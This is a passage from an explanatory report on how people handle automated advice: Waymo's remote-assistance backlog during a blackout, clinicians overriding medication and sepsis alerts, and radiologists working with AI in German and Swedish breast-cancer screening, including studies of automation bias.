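queue = (a − s) × t, and waiting time = queue ÷ s.

The queue also remains after requests fall back to 30 a minute. The agents can then clear only 30 waiting requests a minute while answering new ones, so they need another 20 minutes to catch up.

A real queue would grow more slowly, because a waiting car does not send another request. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 where each moving car has a 9% chance of requesting help in any given minute, the queue would level off once about 333 cars, a third of the fleet, were stopped and waiting, since the other 667 would send only 60 requests a minute. Stopped cars can also create new problems. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others and speculated that poor handling of the queue could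 make delays spiral.

### Why average workload misleads

On an ordinary day, the cars send requests about unrelated problems, such as a badly parked lorry or a closed lane. Suppose each of the 1,000 cars has a 3% chance of sending a request in any minute, independently of the rest. The fleet would average 30 requests a minute and exceed 60 in fewer than one minute in a million. A manager looking at a year of such records would conclude that 60 agents were plenty.

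A blackout makes every car in the fleet more likely to ask for help at the same moment. If each car's chance of asking rises from 3% to 9%, the average number asking rises from 30 to 90, an increase that can't be predicted from records of ordinary days. Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day, along with projected trips and mileage, to make sure it has enough staff. This may predict demand well on a normal Saturday, but the company also needs to estimate how many cars could need help because of a single event.

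The average rate of long stops in San Francisco understates the load on the 70 agents. The 1,593 long stops averaged fewer than two and a half a minute over the 11 hours, but the requests were concentrated in the evening, many never led to a long stop, and the same agents also served other cities.

Other events can also stop many cars at once. Gioino (2026) reported that more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze together in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, trapping some passengers for up to two hours. The same risk exists wherever many copies of one AI system share a group of reviewers. For example, a change in the format of a shop's logs could make every copy of its repair assistant unsure on the same night.

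### What could shorten the wait

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to people. It updated the software to give cars more information about power cuts. It can also now mark a whole region as blacked out, so one person can give an answer that hundreds of cars would otherwise request separately. In the invented example, cutting requests from 90 a minute to 60 would stop the queue from growing.

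The drawback is that people check fewer crossings. Police officers directed traffic at some junctions during the blackout, so a car cannot always treat a dark junction as a simple four-way stop, and one that crosses more decisively must still recognise an officer's signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Nothing links that fault to the blackout update.

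A better rule would account for the length of the queue. A check that makes sense when the answer takes five seconds may not when it takes ten minutes and the car is blocking a junction. Cars could therefore request checks only for more serious uncertainties as the queue gets longer.

Reserve staff would also help, and Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the March hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to bring in a much larger workforce in emergencies. At the January conference, Mark Gruberg, a board member of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance, doubted that any company could have enough remote operators for such events. In the invented example, 30 extra agents would match the surge but have nothing to do on most days, and a surge to 150 requests a minute would still overwhelm them. Agents from other cities can help in a local blackout, but not if a faulty update confuses cars everywhere.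 Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request, so it would have to train any reserves in advance.

Each agent might be able to handle more than one car. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators, found that people could manage several requests at once within certain limits. However, its participants were alert and rested, so the result may not hold for someone who has been clearing a backlog for hours. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, adds staff or makes fewer robotaxis available.

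Priority rules don't change the total work, but they can reduce the harm from delay. If five of every 90 requests come from cars blocking emergency vehicles, agents can answer those five immediately and let the others wait slightly longer. Smith points out that clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that uses short status messages from the cars to identify which are likely to need an operator. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created its own triage system.

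Some cars will still get no answer in time, so they need a safe default. Letting an unanswered request expire works for deleting data, but it could leave a car in the middle of a junction. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) found that many incidents with stopped driverless cars required emergency crews to contact remote staff or disable the self-driving system by hand. Waymo's cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with their remote agents, and a time limit could trigger the same response when agents are too busy to answer. The right default depends on the question. A car unsure about a dark signal could cross cautiously once the junction was clear, or turn onto another street and park, but a car unsure about a school bus should stay where it is.

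Finally, the company can suspend service early, as Koopman recommended. Five minutes into the invented surge, only 150 requests are waiting, and a new one waits two and a half minutes for an answer. Suspension works less well later, because cars already in the queue still need answers and the rest may have to cross dark junctions to return to base. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that Waymo paused rides across the Bay Area ahead of a forecast storm in November 2026, days after some of its robotaxis got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets.

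## Medication and sepsis warnings in hospitals

In many hospitals, software gives doctors more warnings every day than they can use, whereas requests from Waymo's cars in San Francisco overwhelmed the company's staff for one evening. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's record. It interrupts the doctor if it finds a recorded allergy, another drug that interacts badly with the new one, or an unusual dose.

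Most of this software follows fixed rules, such as "warn if the new drug belongs to the same class as one the patient is allergic to", so few people would call it AI today. It is relevant here because it advises while the doctor decides, and because hospitals have the longest record of people overriding a machine's advice. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies. Its oldest data come from late 2000, when prescribers in one study were already overriding about 91% of warnings.

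### What the prescriber sees

Suppose a doctor orders codeine for a patient whose record lists an allergy to morphine, a related drug. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital, which Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) studied in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, the software pauses the order and displays a warning. The doctor can accept the warning, or override it and choose a reason from a list.

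Some warnings also suggest a change. Sanford Health, an American hospital group, warns doctors when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. The warning explains the risk, removes the drug by default and offers naproxen, which suits these patients better (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*). The doctor can also lower the dose, choose another kind of painkiller or keep the original order.

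The reasons doctors give for overriding warnings are poor evidence of what they thought. In Alabama, the most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 43%. Physicians there told the researchers informally that they often expect a warning to be a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

### How often prescribers override

The Alabama hospital's software issued 101,492 allergy warnings in 2023, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% involved the exact drug listed as an allergy. The rest involved related drugs, like codeine in the example above.

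Override rates are lower in other places. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers on three heart wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 warnings. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction warnings in American primary care and found that prescribers overrode 60%, even though many unimportant warnings had already been screened out.

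Reviews sometimes blur these differences. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, put override rates for interaction warnings "consistently" above 90%, but rates in the studies Poly and colleagues collected range from 56% to 96%. The lowest overall rate in Poly and colleagues' review, 46.2%, also needs checking, because the three-year teaching hospital study it is attributed to reported 73.3% for allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug warnings. The two figures probably cover different sets of warnings.

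Computer logs can also overstate how often doctors follow warnings. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who had apparently accepted a warning later entered the same order again. The researchers counted these cases as overrides if the patient got the identical prescription within 48 hours.

### Whether the overrides were right

Pharmacists or doctors usually judge overrides afterwards by checking patients' records against agreed criteria. An override might be appropriate, for instance, if the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. Poly and colleagues list the results of one such study, from intensive care units at a Boston hospital in 2016 and 2017. The last column below multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides judged inappropriate. The result is a rough estimate because the reviewers examined only selected kinds of warning.

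| Warning about | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12 |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 54 |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 17 |
| Allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 14 |
| Age | 2.3% | 14.3% | 2 |

Doctors overrode kidney and dose warnings at almost the same rate, but the dose overrides were wrong far more often. They almost always followed age warnings and were usually wrong when they didn't. The error rates for dose and age overrides are imprecise because they are based on only 41 and 21 overrides, respectively.

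The same hospital's history shows that a rising override rate can result from worse warnings rather than from less careful doctors. Until 2015 the hospital used its own software, which its staff had tailored to avoid needless kidney warnings. It then bought a commercial system, and the total number of warnings rose about fivefold. After the change, half of the kidney overrides that the reviewers examined involved salts such as potassium chloride, for which the warnings had little clinical importance. Between 2009–2011 and 2016–2017, the override rate for kidney warnings in intensive care rose from 74.4% to 97.1%, but the share of overrides that were appropriate also rose, from 27% to 87.5%. Inappropriate overrides therefore fell from about 54 per 100 warnings to about 12.

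In other studies, the doctors were more clearly at fault. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reported that prescribers overrode 78.2% of kidney warnings, and that only 29.4% of the 289 overrides reviewed were appropriate. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises a larger study in which 53% of overrides were appropriate, from 12% for kidney warnings to 92% for allergy warnings.

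The Alabama figures fit both explanations. In 70% of the allergy warnings, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Most of these warnings were probably needless. Doctors checking each warning should have been more cautious when the patient had no record of taking the drug, but they overrode 98.8% of those warnings and 98.9% of the others. They also overrode 98.5% of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions. Some patients with no record of taking the drug may have taken it safely elsewhere, but the nearly identical rates suggest that many doctors were dismissing the warnings out of habit.

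Inappropriate overrides can harm patients. In the Boston study, reviewers found a possible or definite drug injury after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Nearly all of these injuries had other possible causes (severe illness can itself cause confusion, for example), so obeying the warnings would not have prevented all of them.

The share of overrides that reviewers judge appropriate also depends on which overrides they see. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, that share ranges from 0% to 95% for drug interaction warnings. The 0% comes from 15 overrides in a study of cases where the prescriber had dismissed the warning as inaccurate.

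### Why a good test can give mostly false alarms

Warnings about rare conditions are usually wrong even when the test behind them is good. Suppose 1% of patients have a condition. A test detects 90% of those who have it (90% sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who do not (90% specificity). Among 10,000 patients:

- 100 have the condition, and the test flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 do not have it, and the test wrongly flags 990 of them.

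The test flags 1,080 patients, and 90 of them have the condition, so a warning is right about 8% of the time. In general, if b is the share of patients with the condition, the share of warnings that are right, called the positive predictive value, is

b × sensitivity ÷ [b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)].

A doctor who investigated every one of these warnings and made no mistakes would override 92% of them. That is close to the 100% override rate of a doctor who dismissed them all unread and so missed 90 sick patients.

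A hospital can make a larger share of warnings correct by testing only patients at higher risk. If 10% of the tested patients have the condition, half of the warnings are correct. The test would need a specificity of about 99.1% to achieve the same share among the original patients.

Warnings may be worth having even if most of them are false. In the original example, staff examine 12 patients to find one who is ill, which is a good use of time if the examination takes five minutes and the illness is deadly. The examinations soon stop being a good use of time if staff get the same warning about the same patient every hour.

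### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors want to treat it early but often struggle to recognise it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a statistical model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. The model was trained on past cases, unlike the allergy rules, so it is much closer to a modern AI adviser.

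Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before outsiders had properly tested it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It triggered alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843, about 12%, involved sepsis. Only 183 of these correctly flagged patients had not already received timely antibiotics, so the alerts seldom identified a case that doctors had not acted on.

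The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which are unreliable, and had dated its onset from when a doctor intervened. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, but hospitals most need help with the cases doctors miss. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 elsewhere.

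Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, defines sepsis by clinical criteria and lets each hospital train it on local patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, with the alert threshold set at each system so that the model caught 60% of cases.

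| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so alerts that caught 60% of the rest would have caught about 42% of the total.

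Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits to Massachusetts hospitals, with its scores hidden so that they could not influence the doctors. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits. At one threshold, the model caught 82.4% of cases and wrongly flagged 19.3% of the other patients, and 11.4% of its alerts were correct, as the formula predicts. Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

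It is still unclear how much the new version adds to doctors' own judgement. In the cases it caught, its alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system. But in Massachusetts its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, a common step when they suspect sepsis. Some of its predictive accuracy therefore came from what doctors were already doing. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. They report that 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 still had the first.

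### Whether more warnings mean less attention

Many doctors blame alert fatigue for their overrides, and programmers who approve an AI coding tool's actions face a similar problem. The evidence that the number of warnings alone wears down attention is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In the study of kidney warnings, the 40 prescribers who received more than 20 warnings overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for everyone else. Fatigue could explain the difference, but these prescribers may also have treated more patients with long-standing kidney disease and had good reason to dismiss the same warning repeatedly. The fivefold increase in Boston doesn't settle the question either, because the warnings became less useful as their number grew.

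By contrast, Sanford issued only 2,361 painkiller warnings in over four years, each based on the patient's own genetic test. Doctors accepted 62.6% of them overall, but 96.1% for patients who had never taken such a painkiller and 25.1% for those prescribed one in roughly the past year. Doctors apparently paid attention when a warning contained new information. Patients whose warnings were overridden had received slightly more warnings on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Massmann and colleagues accounted for earlier prescriptions and other factors. They counted warnings per patient, however, so the result provides little evidence about doctors who are tired of warnings in general.

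A better test would vary the number of warnings that doctors receive while keeping the share of correct ones the same.

### Fewer and better warnings

A few bad warnings often cause much of the trouble, so the obvious remedy is to remove them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up at the Mayo Clinic, excluding allergy and interaction warnings. Eleven kinds accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One warned doctors that nobody had verified a new patient's medicines, and it often appeared because the doctor had opened the list before the pharmacist had finished it. It interrupted staff 303,166 times in six months, and they overrode it 99% of the time. The clinic could not delete all 11 because some existed to satisfy regulations.

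Masud and colleagues estimate that the Alabama hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy warnings because the patients had apparently tolerated the drugs. The estimate comes from old records, and a trial would have to show that suppressing these warnings is safe. Removing warnings does not guarantee that doctors will heed the rest. In the primary-care study with pre-screened warnings, reviewers judged 32% of the overrides they examined inappropriate, although they sampled only the doctors who overrode warnings most often. For sepsis, Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the total number of alerts, but most of those remaining would be false.

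Hospitals could instead rank warnings by severity and interrupt doctors only for the worst. The available figures compare mild and severe warnings within existing systems, which is weaker evidence than a trial of ranking. In Alabama, doctors overrode nearly every warning, and severity made almost no difference. At Sanford, doctors overrode 30% of warnings for patients with the higher genetic risk and 39% for those with the lower, but this gap may be due to chance after adjusting for other factors. If ranking works, it probably does so by hiding minor warnings, since giving serious ones a more alarming label seems to have little effect.

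Requiring a reason for each override has a poor record of making doctors think, as the meaningless answers in Alabama show. But the reasons can still help a hospital identify and fix faulty warnings in its software. At one hospital, few prescribers chose "inaccurate warning" as their reason for overriding an allergy warning, but when they did, reviewers agreed that the override was appropriate in 40 of 48 cases.

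Machine learning could filter out warnings that are probably false. In the example of 10,000 patients, a filter that removed 90% of the false warnings and 10% of the true ones would leave 99 false and 81 true. The share of warnings that were correct would rise from 8% to 45%, but the filter would also remove the warnings for nine sick patients. There is little evidence from real hospitals. Alruwaili and colleagues note that most research on AI-based decision support comes from single-site studies, and they call for trials at several hospitals that measure injuries from drugs.

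### The hard-stop trial

A hard stop blocks the order, so the doctor can't dismiss the warning with a click. Brian Strom and colleagues tested what they called a "nearly" hard stop in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. It was meant to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, alongside an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with it. Doctors usually have to call the pharmacy to get past such a block.

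Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, and their orders triggered 342 alerts, according to Penn Medicine, the university health system that ran the trial. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The hard stop changed behaviour more than any other remedy described here, with 57.2% of alerts succeeding, compared with 13.5% in the control group, where pharmacists intervened as usual.

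After six months the university's review board ended the trial because treatment had been delayed for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The stop "worked extremely well, but putting it in place actually hurt people," Strom told Fierce Healthcare, in *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*

Treatment was delayed for four patients, about 2% of the 194 hard-stop alerts. Whether those delays were justified depends on how many serious bleeds the stop prevented, but the main outcome was changed orders, not bleeds. The delays show why a rule that is right for most patients still needs a fast way to make exceptions. The drug combination was dangerous in general, but waiting was also dangerous for these four patients, and the software could not distinguish them from the others. A phone call preserves the right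 to override only if someone with authority answers in time, and Waymo's hotline had the same weakness.

In HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, Strom still recommended that hospitals use hard stops, but very sparingly. Strom's example was a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

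## AI in breast-cancer screening in Germany and Sweden

Breast screening has the same basic difficulty as sepsis warnings, because very few of the people tested are ill. In Germany, screening finds cancer in about six of every 1,000 women. The radiologists who read the mammograms (breast X-rays) therefore spend most of their time on healthy women and have to stay alert for the rare cancer.

Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's scan. In Germany they work independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the scan with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or a biopsy. About six in seven recalled women turn out not to have cancer.

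Double reading still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which screening found only about 70% of cancers. Doctors diagnosed the rest between screening rounds. These "interval cancers" tend to be more dangerous. Double reading also takes twice the staff, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

### The German safety net

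*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study that followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The study used an AI made by the Berlin company Vara.

The AI scores each scan for signs of cancer and applies two thresholds. It tags scans with very low scores as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, before the radiologist opens them. The radiologist first reads scans with very high scores without any mark from the AI. If the radiologist calls one of these normal, an alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert. Eisemann and colleagues call this alert the safety net. Scans with scores between the thresholds, about 39%, get neither a tag nor an alert.

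The design came from a study of old scans by Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, which Vara funded. At two test sites, the AI alone found 84.6% of the cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist, and raised more false alarms. The researchers used the AI's answer only where it was confident and the radiologist's answer everywhere else. This combination found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone, with fewer false alarms. Unlike a system that learns to defer, the AI did not estimate how well the radiologist would do on a particular scan. The calculation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the AI, but in practice they did not always do so.

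In PRAIM, a woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used Vara's software. The table shows how the safety net worked in this group of 260,739 women.

| Step | Women | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gave a very high score | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| A radiologist called the scan normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
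| The clinic recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts they saw, whereas prescribers in Alabama overrode nearly all their allergy warnings. Most of the radiologists' alerts were false alarms, as only about one in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. But alerts appeared for fewer than one woman in 100, and never when the radiologist had already found the scan suspicious.

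The 204 cancers were 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist could have noticed some of them. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some DCIS never becomes dangerous, and finding it can lead to needless treatment.

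Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. A pharmacist can judge a drug override from the patient's record, but a woman whose radiologist rejects an alert may have no further tests. Any cancer she has may then be found only through symptoms or at her next screening. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine these cases after two to three years of follow-up.

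### Scans that the AI tagged as normal

Radiologists also sometimes went against the AI when it tagged a scan as normal. They sent 8,032 of the 154,891 such scans in the AI group to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses.

These recalls found one cancer for every 95 women, compared with one for every 2.7 women recalled after an accepted alert. They account for 16% of all recalls in the AI group but 1.2% of the cancers. Overruling the normal tag saved a few women from a missed cancer but sent 1,885 others for tests they did not need. Some of the 8,032 referrals were probably not deliberate overrides, because they came from radiologists who had never seen the tag. For 152,970 women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used Vara's software, and the other did not see its results.

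The figure of 20 includes only cancers that the AI wrongly tagged as normal and a radiologist caught. A cancer that the AI and both radiologists missed would not appear in the data.

The AI also scored scans in the control group, whose radiologists did not use Vara's software for their reports, so the two groups can be roughly compared. Radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers among 107,164 normal-tagged scans, or 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. Automation bias could explain this gap if the tag made radiologists less careful. But radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with normal-tagged scans (1.2%, compared with 1.1%), which does not suggest less care. The gap could also be due to chance, because there were few cancers, and the two groups were not strictly comparable.

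Reading times are similarly ambiguous. Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged as normal, 30 seconds on an unmarked one and 99 seconds on one with a safety-net alert. They may have read the tagged scans quickly because those scans were easy, or because they trusted the tag. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure how long radiologists took when reading without the AI, so they could not separate the two explanations.

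### How far to trust the German results

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, but this difference could be due to chance. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) accounted for 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 women. The rise in invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue, was smaller and could also be due to chance.

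The finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the statistical adjustment. In the raw figures, radiologists recalled 44.5 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. The AI group also had more cancers, at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 6.0.

Adjustment was necessary because radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI software, and they could see the normal tags before deciding. Some read all the tagged scans in Vara's software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, so the AI group had more than its share of easy scans. They switched because Vara's software could not at first enlarge all four images together, and because marking suspicious areas in the usual program made consensus conferences easier. Some control scans were also not free of AI influence, because a radiologist who had seen the worklist knew that the AI had not tagged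 them as normal.

Eisemann and colleagues discovered this habit during the study and changed their analysis. They used the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag to estimate how likely each scan was to be read with the AI, and gave the most weight to scans with about an even chance. When they repeated the analysis with a dummy treatment in place of the AI, they found almost no effect, as they should have. This is good evidence that the method works, but it can't rule out unrecorded differences between the groups.

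Two Vara employees, Christian Leibig and chief technology officer Stefan Bunk, co-wrote the study. Vara says on *PRAIM*, a page promoting the results, that 40% of Germany's screening centres use its AI, so the company had a clear interest in the outcome. The team published its data and code, so others can check the analysis.

### Leaving normal scans unread

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. The radiologists would have missed the 20 cancers they found among the tagged scans and avoided 1,905 recalls.

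The saving in time would have been smaller than the saving in scans, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on normal-tagged scans and 67 seconds on the others. The normal-tagged scans therefore took up a little under half of the reading time in the AI group.

The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as before. But those scans would contain more than twice the usual share of cancers, which could make radiologists more alert or more inclined to recall healthy women. Radiologists would also see far fewer ordinary scans and, by Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, might become worse at recognising what is normal. An unnoticed decline in the AI's accuracy would also become more dangerous, because no radiologist would look for missed cancers in the scans it had tagged as normal.

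### The Swedish trial

In Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, which kept radiologists from choosing their own cases. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a Swedish procedure in which an AI gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads scans that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. If the software fails to produce a score, two radiologists read the scan as usual. Radiologists can see the score from the start, but they are told to examine the images before turning on marks that highlight suspicious areas. These marks are available only for scores of 8 and above.

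Lång and colleagues deliberately used automation bias in their trial, wanting "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low AI score to make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer.

The screening results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and the number of interval cancers over the following two years comes from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

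| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI in the trial did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. They also rejected many of the AI's strongest warnings. The researchers had told them to recall women whose scans the AI ranked in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women. Of the 189 women they recalled from this group in the first part of the trial, 136 had cancer.

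The trial's main purpose was to compare interval cancers, because a system that finds more cancers at screening could still miss dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This is a non-inferiority result, meaning that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate by more than 20%, the limit set in advance. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer cases with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

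The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should give two groups of this size roughly the same number of cancers in the long run, which leaves a gap of 65 to explain. Some of these are probably slow-growing cancers that standard reading would have found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, although Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of DCIS. Chance could also account for part of the gap. If the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening.

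### What happens when the AI is wrong

A laboratory experiment had much less reassuring results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

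| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI's suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 test scans, so the earlier formula gives a joint accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced ones. Copying every suggestion would have been more accurate than the inexperienced group and almost as accurate as the very experienced one. The very experienced group had only five members (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023), so its figures are imprecise.

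The experiment compared scans that had correct AI suggestions with scans that had wrong ones, rather than the same scans with and without AI, so some of the fall in accuracy could come from differences between the scans. Matching an exact category is also harder than deciding whether to recall a woman, and some wrong categories would not change her care.

In a newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers judged 60 cases without AI and then judged the same cases with a commercial AI at least six weeks later. On 14 cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these scans slightly less often when they had the AI.

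False alarms did not have the same effect. The AI wrongly flagged 14 healthy women's scans, of which readers cleared a median of 39% with AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal scan on which the AI put low scores on three areas, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which could partly explain why they missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women.

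### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is the error rate. Dratsch's suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, which Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* is far above the rate for systems in clinical use. If the suggestions had been right 99% of the time, and the inexperienced radiologists had responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the test, their joint accuracy would have been 79% instead of 62%. They would still have failed to correct most of the AI's errors, but there would have been few of them. A more accurate AI might also encourage complacency, making each error harder to catch.

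The large studies and the experiments also measure different things. A trial that reports only the total number of cancers found would not show the cancers that readers missed because of the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 women in a screening programme have a visible cancer and the AI fails to flag 70 of them. If readers' detection of those 70 falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in the British experiment, they miss 22 more cancers. But if the AI's marks raise detection of the other 630 from 80% to 90%, readers find 63 more, for a net gain of 41 cancers detected.

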